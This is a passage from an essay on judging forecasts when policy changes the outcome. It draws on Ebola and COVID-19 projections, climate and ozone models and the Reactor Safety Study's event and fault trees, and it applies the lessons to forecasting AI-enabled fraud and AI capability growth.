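Sierra Leone provides better evidence about the model. The CDC had projected about 7,600 reported cases there by 27 December without further action, and the country reported 9,409 despite taking action. If that action prevented any cases, the projection was too low, because there would have been even more cases without it. Better reporting may explain part of the gap. The CDC estimated that there were two actual cases for every reported one by December, down from 2.5 in the original study. Adjusted for unreported cases, the projection was 19,000 and the outcome about 18,800. Even then, the model would be right only if all the work in Sierra Leone had prevented almost no cases.

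### Report 9

Imperial published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) on 16 March 2020. The report simulated individual people who met at home, at school, at work and in the community. In the simulation, each infected person at first infected 2.4 others on average, and 0.9% of infections were fatal. Without controls or changes in behaviour, the virus would infect 81% of the population and kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Multiplying 81% of Britain's 65 million people by 0.9% gives a similar figure of about 470,000 deaths.

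The researchers also simulated what they called mitigation, which slows an epidemic without stopping it. The best combination was isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping older people away from others. This would halve deaths, but patients would still need eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. Ferguson and colleagues therefore preferred suppression, which aims to make the epidemic shrink. That would require the whole population to reduce its contacts, possibly until a vaccine arrived 18 months or more later.

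The British government had been planning something closer to mitigation, which was expected to result in 250,000 deaths, according to BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020). On the day of the report, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told people to avoid social contact, a change the article linked to the new figures. He announced a national lockdown a week later.

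By mid-2022, more than 200,000 British death certificates had mentioned Covid-19. This number can't be used to judge the accuracy of the projections of 510,000 and 250,000 deaths, because Britain imposed and lifted several sets of restrictions, new variants spread, and most people received vaccines. The difference between 510,000 and the actual toll also doesn't measure how many lives the government saved. Ferguson and colleagues called the no-action case unlikely, because people would probably have changed their behaviour even without government orders.

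It is fair to criticise the model's inputs. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine noted in an appraisal, *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), that the research behind the fatality estimates had to adjust for many undetected cases in China. Ferguson and colleagues gave a range of 0.4% to 1.4% for the share of infections that are fatal. With the rest of the model unchanged, that range implies about 230,000 to 790,000 deaths in Great Britain.

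A later statement by Ferguson is easier to check because it assumed the restrictions then in place. On 25 March, he told a parliamentary committee that British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 and could be much lower, according to a news report quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020). His earlier figure of 510,000 assumed no restrictions, so he was not retracting it. The official toll passed 20,000 a month later, while the lockdown was still in force, so a change in policy does not explain the error.

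### Two sources of error

*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton and Lessler, 2025) offers a general way to separate these criticisms. It divides a projection's error into model miscalibration, which would remain if the assumed conditions had occurred, and scenario deviation, which arises because they did not occur.

Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospitalisations in a region if 30% of people get vaccinated. In fact 40% do, and 1,000 people go to hospital. The projection looks perfect. But suppose that 1,200 people would have gone to hospital if only 30% had been vaccinated. Write M for the model's projection and T for the true number at a given level of vaccination. Then

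M(30%) − T(40%) = [M(30%) − T(30%)] + [T(30%) − T(40%)]

= (1,000 − 1,200) + (1,200 − 1,000)

= −200 + 200 = 0.

The first bracket is model miscalibration and the second is scenario deviation. The two errors cancelled because the model's projection was 200 hospitalisations too low and the extra vaccinations prevented 200 hospitalisations. Howerton and Lessler define the total error as the sum of the two errors' absolute values, which is 400 here.

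They argue that miscalibration matters most, because officials use projections to compare policies. Suppose the model also correctly projects 800 hospitalisations at 50% vaccination. It then implies that raising vaccination from 30% to 50% would prevent 200 hospitalisations, when the increase would really prevent 400. Officials might reject a vaccination campaign that was worth its cost, and the apparently perfect projection would give them no reason to doubt the model.

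The difficulty is that nobody observes T(30%). It is a counterfactual outcome, and Howerton and Lessler describe three ways to deal with it.

### Scoring only the closest scenarios

The simplest approach is to wait and score only the projections whose assumptions came close to what happened. The evaluator has to decide how close is close enough. In the example, a tolerance of ten percentage points would admit the 30% projection and give it an error of zero, while five points would leave no projection to score. Even with a good tolerance, the evaluator learns little about the excluded scenarios, such as one in which nobody gets vaccinated.

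### Rerunning the model at the actual conditions

The other two approaches need results from many places where conditions differed. Suppose three groups of similar regions reached different vaccination levels, and the modellers rerun their model for each level.

| Vaccination | Actual hospitalisations | Model rerun at that level | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1,100 | 950 | −150 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
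| 45% | 900 | 850 | −50 |

The rerun removes scenario deviation, so the errors in the last column come only from miscalibration. The evaluator then fits a line to those errors and extends it to 30%, where the estimated error is −200.

One rerun would not be enough, because a model that left out vaccination and always projected 900 hospitalisations would have the same error of −100 at 40%, but would be 300 too low at 30%.

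This approach relies on the modellers' honesty, because they know what happened by the time they rerun the model and could adjust it to look better. Howerton and Lessler suggest preparing a simple substitute in advance that approximates the model's output for any level of vaccination. The approach also assumes that vaccination levels are unrelated to the model's errors. If regions with poor health data also vaccinated fewer people, the line might partly reflect bad data.

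### Estimating what would have happened

Evaluators can also estimate the missing outcome without rerunning the model, using established methods for estimating causal effects from observational data. In the table, actual hospitalisations fall by 100 for every five-percentage-point rise in vaccination, so a line through them gives 1,200 at 30%. The original projection of 1,000 was therefore 200 too low.

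Those methods have to account for other differences between regions. If people in highly vaccinated regions also wore masks more often, the line would overstate the benefit of vaccination by including some of the benefit of masks. A straight line may also be wrong. Once enough people are immune, an epidemic can shrink rapidly, and an epidemic model may represent this better than a curve fitted to a few regions.

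### A test in 50 imaginary places

Howerton and Lessler tested all three approaches in a simulation, where they could calculate outcomes that nobody observes in real life. They created epidemics in 50 places, with vaccination levels that varied randomly from 30% to 50%. The simulated forecasters misjudged how fast the disease spread, and projected the size of each epidemic at exactly 30% and 50% vaccination.

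Scoring only the closest scenario gave biased estimates of miscalibration for both the 30% and 50% vaccination scenarios. In this set-up, every place closest to the 30% scenario had vaccinated at least 30% of its people, and usually more, so its epidemic was smaller than the scenario implied. This made the 30% projections look too high, and the opposite bias made the 50% projections look too low.

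The other two approaches, reruns and estimating the missing outcomes, were more accurate. The researchers compared the estimated errors with the true ones for each model and vaccination level, 20 comparisons in all. With reruns, the estimated spread of errors showed no statistically significant difference from the true spread in 14 of the 20, compared with 10 when the missing outcomes were estimated. The two approaches were about equally good at estimating the average error.

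These results are modest given how favourable the conditions were. The imaginary data had no mistakes, the reruns were done honestly, and the forecasters' models had roughly the right structure. Estimating the missing outcomes well also required knowing how fast the disease spread in each place, which nobody would know exactly in a real epidemic. Howerton and Lessler still recommend estimating outcomes in most cases, and using reruns as well when possible. They would score only the closest scenarios when neither method is available.

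### Splitting the error for Liberia

Later calculations by CDC researchers allow a rough split of the error for Liberia. The no-action projection for 31 October 2014 was about 23,000 cases, and Liberia had reported 6,525. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, refitted the model using data up to mid-November. It matched the epidemic well when it assumed that, from 23 September, 20% of patients were in treatment units and 35% were in community care or similar settings. When it assumed that all these patients were at home without isolation, it produced about 15,300 cases, roughly 9,100 more than its fitted total of 6,218.

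If 15,300 is a fair estimate of what would have happened without more action, the original projection was too high by 7,700 because of miscalibration and by another 8,800 because people acted, so each accounts for about half of the error.

The split could be wrong in either direction. The 15,300 figure was calculated as if no patients received effective care, but the original projection included such care for some of them. Allowing for that care would lower the figure and make the miscalibration larger. Liberians may also have begun to change their behaviour before 23 September, in which case some of the apparent miscalibration is scenario deviation. Washington and Meltzer also fitted the same model to the known outcome before using it to estimate what would have happened. An independent estimate based on differences between Liberia's counties would be more convincing.

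### The Covid-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, in which many teams of American researchers made projections together, provides a much larger test. It began in December 2020 and produced nearly 1.8 million national and state projections. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assesses the 14 rounds that the hub had published by November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospitalisations and deaths for three months to a year under the same four scenarios. In most rounds, the scenarios combined two possibilities for one uncertain factor, such as high or low vaccination, with two for another, such as a more or less infectious variant.

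To decide which projections to score, Howerton and colleagues first removed the weeks after an unexpected variant reached half of US infections. A variant did so in seven of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. They then kept the scenarios that best matched actual vaccination and what scientists had learned about the variants. This left only 31% of the combinations of scenario and week.

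The hub merged the teams' projections into a single projection, called an ensemble. Its main method averages the probabilities that the models give to each outcome, after leaving out the highest and lowest values. If one model projects 100 to 200 deaths and another projects 800 to 900, averaging probabilities keeps both possibilities, while averaging the ends of the ranges would give 450 to 550, a range that is unlikely under either model. The AI Futures Project combines its three forecasting methods in a way similar to the hub's main method, but with chosen weights.

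The ensemble was more reliable than any single model. Across 14 rounds and three outcomes, it ranked first in 19 of 42 comparisons and in the top three in 39. Its projections were also less overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the actual number of hospitalisations 95% of the time did so 80% of the time for the ensemble and 42% of the time for the median individual model.

Howerton and colleagues also compared the ensemble with a simple rule that assumes the current level will continue. Their score penalises ranges that are too wide or that miss the outcome. The ensemble's penalty was 39% smaller than the rule's for hospitalisations and 58% smaller for deaths. Compared with ordinary forecasts made only four weeks ahead, its penalty was 41% larger for hospitalisations and about twice as large for deaths. This is not surprising, since those forecasters usually had much more recent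 data.

Turning points were the hardest to predict. The ensemble identified only 24% of the periods in which cases, hospitalisations or deaths were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning. It missed the timing and size of the Delta wave in 2021, even though the scenarios had allowed for how infectious that variant was. Howerton and colleagues suggest that this was partly because vaccine protection faded quickly and people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer. The ensemble did much better on the first Omicron wave, when behaviour was more stable and early data from South Africa were available.

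These scores come from the scenarios closest to reality, so they have the weakness that Howerton and Lessler later demonstrated. Good models with accurate assumptions should do best in those scenarios, but this happened in only 57% of the comparisons. In the other 43%, the ensemble sometimes did well for the wrong reasons. Choosing scenarios afterwards also favours the hub over ordinary forecasters, who get only one attempt. Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to check the hub's assumptions about social distancing and similar policies, so the evaluation is weakest on how governments and the public responded.

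### Measuring the effect of a decision

Someone choosing a policy needs to know the difference between two scenarios more than the exact level of either. If a model's projections are 200 too high both with and without a vaccination campaign, its estimate of the campaign's benefit is still correct.

The uncertainty in that difference is hard to calculate from the hub's files because each team submits a separate distribution for each scenario. Suppose a model's low, middle and high projections are 800, 1,000 and 1,500 deaths without vaccines, and 500, 600 and 900 with them. If any projection without vaccines could be paired with any projection with them, vaccines might prevent as many as 1,000 deaths (1,500 − 500) or cause as many as 100 (800 − 900).

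*Robust Scenario Interpretation from Multi-model Prediction Efforts* (Lu and Srivastava, 2022) narrows this range by assuming that whatever makes an epidemic worse without vaccines also makes it worse with them. A more infectious variant, for example, would raise deaths in both cases. Low projections without vaccines are then compared with low projections with them, and high with high, so vaccines prevent 300, 400 or 600 deaths. The assumption may not hold exactly, so Lu and Srivastava also estimate how far each model departs from it and widen the range to match. Their method describes the model's uncertainty about the benefit, but a model that is wrong about how vaccines work will still give the wrong answer.

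### Using the methods for AI

Forecasters could use these methods for AI-assisted fraud and cybercrime, which affect many countries, banks and companies with different defences. One of Murray and colleagues' models of cyberattacks assumes that defences stay the same. Researchers could rerun it with each country's actual defences, compare the results with reported losses, and estimate how wrong the model would have been if defences had not changed.

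Forecasters would need a reliable measure of defences against fraud, which is harder to obtain than a vaccination rate. Countries that suffer the most fraud may also spend the most on preventing it, so a simple comparison could make good defences look harmful. Criminals can also move from a well-defended country to a poorly defended one, so one country's policy can change the losses in another. Epidemiologists face the same problem when infected people travel.

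The effect of AI's abilities would be harder to test, because developers often release a new model in many countries at about the same time. Researchers could look for differences in how quickly criminals adopt it, or compare countries where it is available with countries where it is not. Without such differences, researchers comparing countries would learn much more about the value of better defences than about the danger of a better model.

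Howerton and Lessler recommend choosing scenarios that people can measure and writing the evaluation plan before the results are known. For example, an AI forecaster could state what share of banks will check large transfers by phone instead of assuming "moderate" defences.

None of this would work for a single global catastrophe. With only one world and one set of policies, researchers could not compare places to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They could rerun a model with the controls that governments actually imposed, but if no catastrophe followed, they would still learn very little about the risk without those controls, as with forecasters A and B in the first section.

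The reasoning used for Sierra Leone requires data from only one place, but it can detect only underestimates. If fraud losses exceeded a no-action projection even though banks had improved their defences, the projection was probably too low. Losses below the projection could mean that the defences worked or that the model overestimated the danger.

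## Climate and ozone projections

Climate scientists have only one planet to study, so they can't compare outcomes in dozens of places as epidemiologists do. But they can check what people emitted separately from how the climate responded.

Radiative forcing links emissions to warming. It is a change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, measured in watts per square metre. Extra carbon dioxide increases the forcing by trapping heat, while some air pollution reduces it by reflecting sunlight. Future emissions depend on economic growth, technology and politics, but the warming from a given forcing depends on physics. As Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains, modellers choose a handful of scenarios that cover a wide range of plausible futures and calculate the warming for each, rather than trying to guess the one path that emissions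 will take.

### Seventeen old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, dating from 1970 to 2001, with the warming that followed. It counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. On a direct comparison of temperatures, ten projections were consistent, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

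Wrong assumptions about emissions could have caused some of these failures. In eight of the 17 projections, the forcing was significantly stronger or weaker than it turned out to be. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also calculated the warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as

implied transient climate response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF.

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the temperature rises by 0.5°C while the forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the measure is 1.85°C. A model with the right physics and emissions that are too high will overestimate both forcing and warming, but the ratio between them will still be about right.

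On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five of the seven that had failed the direct comparison now passed, and one that had passed, J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, now failed. Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the study, writes in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Mitchell got the temperature right because he made the climate too sensitive and the forcing too small, and the two errors cancelled. Several other models from the 1970s had a milder version of the same problem. They ignored the time oceans take to warm, which exaggerated the response, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which reduced the forcing.

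The improvement from ten to 14 is less impressive than it sounds. Scientists are unsure how much forcing air pollution has caused, which makes the second test easier to pass. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both tests, so allowing for the actual forcing raised some scores and lowered others.

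A score of 0.69 is still good, especially for the early models. In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades, so anyone who extended that trend would have got the direction wrong. Schmidt works at the NASA institute that built one of the models the study assesses, which is a reason for caution, but the researchers published their data and code, so others can check the results.

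### Hansen's three scenarios

That model was James Hansen's. In June 1988 he told the US Senate that he was 99% sure global warming had begun, and the same year he and his colleagues published projections for three scenarios. Emissions grow fast in Scenario A and more slowly in Scenario B, which they called "perhaps the most plausible of the three". In Scenario C, drastic cuts hold greenhouse forcing roughly constant after 2000.

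Critics have often used these projections to argue that climate models exaggerate. Scenario B did overestimate the warming from 1988 to 2017, by about 54%. But its forcing also grew 27% faster than the actual forcing, so its warming per unit of forcing was too high by a factor of only

1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21.

Hausfather and colleagues count Scenario B as consistent on their second measure because an excess of this size is within the margin of error. The excess may still reflect a real fault in Hansen's model, in which doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 4.2°C. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, suggested in 2018 that a model with about 3.6°C of warming from the same doubling would probably have matched the observations better.

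RealClimate also compared all three scenarios with what happened between 1984 and 2017. Dividing each trend by the scenario's relative forcing gives a rough idea of the warming that the model would have projected with the right forcing:

| | Warming per decade | Forcing relative to actual | Warming divided by relative forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.33°C | About 2 | 0.17°C |
| Scenario B | 0.28°C | About 1.25 | 0.22°C |
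| Scenario C | 0.16°C | About 0.6 | 0.27°C |
| Actual | 0.19–0.21°C | 1 | 0.19–0.21°C |

The adjustment works well for Scenario B and badly for Scenario C. All three results come from the same model, so if warming were proportional to forcing, the last column would show the same figure for each. The figures differ because oceans warm slowly. In Scenario A, the forcing rises so fast that much of the warming it will cause has not happened yet. In Scenario C, the forcing levels off, but the planet keeps warming because of earlier emissions. Dividing warming by forcing is therefore reliable only if the forcing rises steadily and at roughly the actual rate. For a case like Scenario C, rerunning the model with the actual forcing would be better, because the model calculates the delay itself.

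The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. made a different criticism in 2008, which he repeated in a comment under Schmidt's article. He agreed that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but argued that the observed warming lay outside the range of all three scenarios. By 2017 the observed warming was inside the range, between Scenarios B and C. In 2008 there were only 20 years of data, so ordinary variation in the weather could still hide the differences between the scenarios.

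RealClimate calculates that almost all of Scenario B's excess forcing came from its overestimate of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of industrial gases that trap heat. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, when no treaty limited CFCs. Governments agreed to limit them four years later, because of a separate warning about the ozone layer.

### The ozone warning

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because the gases are stable and not very toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that this stability was dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. There, ultraviolet light breaks the CFCs apart and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

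Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above one of their stations had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into an almost complete ban.

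Richard Stolarski, an atmospheric scientist who had studied ozone loss since the 1970s, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the Montreal Protocol to work as well as it has, and that he had been naive about the politics. If he had published a forecast for the ozone layer in 1987, it would probably have been too pessimistic, even if he had got the chemistry exactly right.

### The world avoided

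*What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman, Oman, Stolarski and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without those regulations. It assumed that production of CFCs and similar chemicals would grow by 3% a year, and used a model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds all affect one another.

In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Ozone loss near the poles lasts all year instead of appearing only in spring. In the lower stratosphere above the tropics, ozone stays constant until about 2053 and then falls almost to zero within five years. Rising air cools the region until the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole can begin there too. By 2060 the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn has more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes in summer.

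These figures depend heavily on the assumed growth rate of production, which can't be determined from chemistry. Growth of 3% a year multiplies annual production by ten between 1987 and 2065, while growth of 1.5% multiplies it by about three.

Newman and colleagues also assumed that nobody would respond to the ozone loss. Without the Montreal Protocol, governments would probably have acted later, as sunburn became more common and crops suffered. The difference between the simulation and the real world therefore measures the benefit of having any controls at all, which is larger than the benefit of signing the treaty in 1987. Still, an agreement 20 years later would have left far more chlorine in the air, and CFCs take decades to break down.

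### Why scientists believe in a collapse nobody saw

Few atmospheric scientists doubt that the world would have lost a large part of its ozone without controls on CFCs, even though nobody has observed such a world. The main reason is that they could test the steps in the argument separately. For example, chemists measured how fast chlorine reacts with ozone in the laboratory, without having to assume anything about treaties or future CFC sales.

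The Antarctic hole then provided a full-scale test. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is usually in compounds that don't harm ozone. In 1986 Susan Solomon and others proposed that icy clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, convert these compounds into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring. Other researchers attributed the hole to changes in the winds or in solar activity. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the hole and found that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, rose sharply where ozone fell, a pattern that winds alone would not have produced.

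The hole also showed that earlier models had underestimated the danger because they left out the reactions on cloud surfaces. This is a reason to trust the mechanism more than any particular number.

The treaty then provided a test of whether chlorine was the main cause of ozone loss. If it was not, there was no reason to expect ozone to start recovering when chlorine fell. Monitoring stations recorded that total chlorine from controlled gases began falling in the mid-1990s, and Paul Newman told Live Science, in *Climate Success Story*, that the decline was as scientists had expected. In 2016 Solomon and her colleagues reported the first clear signs that the Antarctic ozone layer was healing. Two years later, NASA researchers used satellite measurements to show that chlorine in the hole was falling and that winter ozone loss had declined by about 20% since 2005.

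The ozone layer has recovered more slowly than some scientists hoped. Newman expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by 2032. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment put the date at around 2040 for most of the world and 2066 for the Antarctic.

The evidence is weaker for the most dramatic parts of the simulation. Observations cover only the amounts of chlorine that the atmosphere has contained so far, and the simulated amounts for the 2050s are many times higher. Nobody has seen the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole destroy ozone above the tropics. Whether they occur there depends on how much the air cools, which depends on the simulated winds. In 2012 another group, using a different model, also found a global collapse around the middle of the century, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. But the two models use much of the same chemistry, and any mistakes in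 it could affect both. There is good reason to believe that CFCs would have done severe damage, but much less to believe that the tropical collapse would have started in 2053 rather than 2040 or 2080.

Forecasters A and B in the first section had identical records once the government imposed controls. The ozone case shows how people can sometimes choose between two such forecasters. Someone who thought CFCs were harmless would also have predicted that ozone would survive under the treaty, but would not have expected high levels of chlorine monoxide inside the ozone hole.

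### Which world without policy?

Estimating what a policy has achieved requires a baseline scenario of what would have happened without the policy. Climate researchers have argued for years about one such scenario, RCP8.5, in which radiative forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, the scenario's developers intended it as a very high baseline, at the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available, and did not assign it a likelihood. But the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientists and journalists often described it as "business as usual".

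In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this label was misleading. Hausfather had recently written that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), pointing out that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied on Hausfather's earlier piece. Mann's concern about how people will use a lower forecast is fair, but it is not evidence that the forecast is wrong.

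Later in 2020, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5, arguing that total carbon dioxide emissions had followed it closely so far. Hausfather and Peters replied that newer scenarios with lower emissions matched near-term emissions much better. Neither comparison could show what would happen by 2100, because high and low scenarios usually stay close together for the first couple of decades.

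High-emissions scenarios are useful even if they are unlikely. Engineers designing a sea wall may want to know the worst case. In a simulation, strong forcing also makes the effect of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from natural variation. And warming could be severe even with lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected or thawing soils release a lot of carbon.

In April 2026 the researchers who prepare scenarios for the next major climate assessment dropped scenarios with emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren and colleagues, 2026) called such emissions implausible, partly because renewable energy had become so cheap. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster) reports that President Trump took this as an admission that the United Nations' climate projections had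 been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

That conclusion confuses emissions with the climate's response to them. Dropping a scenario because emissions won't be that high is no evidence about how much warming such emissions would cause. According to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from a group of scenario modellers, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the highest new scenario, and even the lowest no longer stays below 1.5°C.

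It is harder to say whether RCP8.5 was ever a reasonable picture of a world without climate policy. Its defenders can argue that subsidies and regulations prevented the high emissions by making renewable energy cheap, while its critics can argue that it always assumed too much coal. Both explanations fit the emissions that occurred, but the answer affects estimates of how much warming policies prevent. Suppose current policies lead to 2.5°C of warming. They prevent 2°C if the world would have warmed by 4.5°C without them, but only 1°C if it would have warmed by 3.5°C.

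The new scenarios have more clearly stated purposes. Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, quotes the scenarios' own description of the highest one as an exploration of a world that departs sharply from current trends. The medium scenario shows the consequences of current policies. A city planning its drains can use the medium scenario for its main estimate and the high one to see what would happen if that estimate were badly wrong.

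### Rerunning an AI forecast

AI forecasters could separate inputs from response in the same way. In an invented example, a forecaster expects a capability index to rise by 30 points in two years because developers will double their training compute five times. Developers double it only three times, and the index rises by 18 points, 12 fewer than forecast. The index rose by 6 points per doubling, as the forecaster had assumed, so all of the error came from the forecast of compute.

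If the index had instead risen 30 points after only three doublings, or ten points per doubling, the forecast would have looked perfect only because two errors cancelled, as they did for Mitchell.

The comparison needs a good estimate of the input. If outsiders know only that developers doubled their compute between 2.5 and 3.5 times, the actual response could be from 5.1 to 7.2 points per doubling. AI companies publish little about their training runs, so this uncertainty may be larger than the climate scientists' uncertainty about air pollution.

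Forecasters can make a later rerun possible by saving the data it would need. Hausfather and colleagues could include an early paper only if it gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and they had to read some of the other forcings off printed graphs. An AI forecaster should therefore save the assumed compute for each month and define "compute" exactly. It might mean the chips a company owns, the computing power used in one training run, or the effective compute in the AI Futures model, which already includes better algorithms. Anyone who confused these would miscalculate the response per doubling of compute.

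The archive should also include the code, the fitted parameters, the data behind them and any expert estimates. It should specify the exact version of the index, because a later version may give the same AI system a different score, as METR's revised tasks did for GPT-5. An independent organisation should hold a dated copy so that nobody can quietly adjust the model once the results are known. For AI, the simple substitute model that Howerton and Lessler recommend could be a table of the projected index for zero to eight doublings.

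Even a perfect archive can't guarantee that the response stays the same. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the same way whatever people think of a climate projection, but the gain from more compute depends on how researchers use that compute, so the Lucas critique applies to it. Researchers may also run short of good training data, or the index may stop rising because AI systems can already do nearly all the tasks in it.

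Suppose the first two doublings in the example each added seven points and the third added four. The average is still six, so the forecast appears to have the response right. But if the next two doublings add two points each, the index will have risen 22 points after five doublings, not 30. Forecasters should therefore check the response to each doubling as well as the average, and a match over three doublings is only weak evidence about the fourth and fifth.

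## Reactor accident estimates and near misses

Climate scientists could compare their models with decades of measured temperatures, but engineers assessing nuclear reactors in the early 1970s had no comparable record. They most feared a core melt, in which the fuel loses its cooling water, overheats and melts. No commercial water-cooled reactor had ever had one. A 1957 government study had calculated that the worst such accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, officials estimated its probability by polling experts, who put it at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The officials admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

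The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), led by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen, replaced the poll with a calculation. His team had no data on core melts, but it had some on pumps, valves and human mistakes, and it worked out how these smaller failures could combine to cause one.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one failure and follows what could happen next. In an invented example, a small pipe leak occurs once in 100 reactor-years. The emergency pumps should replace the lost water, but they fail 1% of the time. If the pumps fail, the operators try to restore cooling another way, and they fail 10% of the time.

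| What happens after a leak | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps work | 99% | Core safe |
| Pumps fail, operators restore cooling | 0.9% | Core safe |
| Pumps fail, operators fail | 0.1% | Core melt |

The rate of core melts from such leaks is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000 reactor-years. The full estimate adds up the results for every kind of initial failure.

A fault tree works backwards, from a failure to its possible causes. It can supply figures such as the 1% for the pumps. Suppose that the reactor has two pumps, that either is enough, and that both use the same power supply. Cooling then fails if both pumps break down or if the power fails. If each pump breaks down 5% of the time and the power fails 0.75% of the time, the probability is about

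0.05 × 0.05 + 0.0075 = 0.01.

The power supply matters most here because losing it disables both pumps at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Analysts who left out the power supply would put the chance of losing both pumps at 0.25%, and their estimate of core melts would be a quarter of the correct figure.

### The estimate and its critics

Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concedes in its history of the study that limited data made the calculations uncertain, and that the executive summary nevertheless presented the low probabilities with great assurance. After critics attacked the study, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it.

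Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in that estimate. The team had handled common-cause failures badly, and the reviewers did not believe its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. But the team had made many cautious assumptions, and it did not account for operators' ability to improvise, as they had done during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

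The reviewers' most striking example concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts (10⁻¹²). If instead 1% of single failures affect all three rods, the figure is one in a million (10⁻⁶). The team treated these as lower and upper limits and took their geometric mean:

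√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

Lewis and colleagues called the lower limit absurd and saw no reason to think that the truth lay midway between the lower and upper limits on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the two limits is 500 times higher than that midpoint. Lewis and colleagues thought it better to give only a range when the data are this poor.

The Reactor Safety Study's estimates could also be checked against real failures. A test at a German reactor of American design revealed that the whole emergency shutdown system did not work. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. Assuming monthly tests, Lewis and colleagues calculated from this count that such a system would fail about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, four to five times the study's figure.

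Rasmussen's team had also examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100. One of the two had an automatic pump cut-off that made core melts after a failed shutdown ten times less likely, but many other reactors lacked it.

The power industry's researchers disputed part of the review. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends earlier work by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the core-melt estimate was probably too high and, if it was too low, was at most four times too low. The NRC agreed with the reviewers enough to withdraw any endorsement of the executive summary.

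### No accidents, then one

A record without accidents does say something about the risk. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

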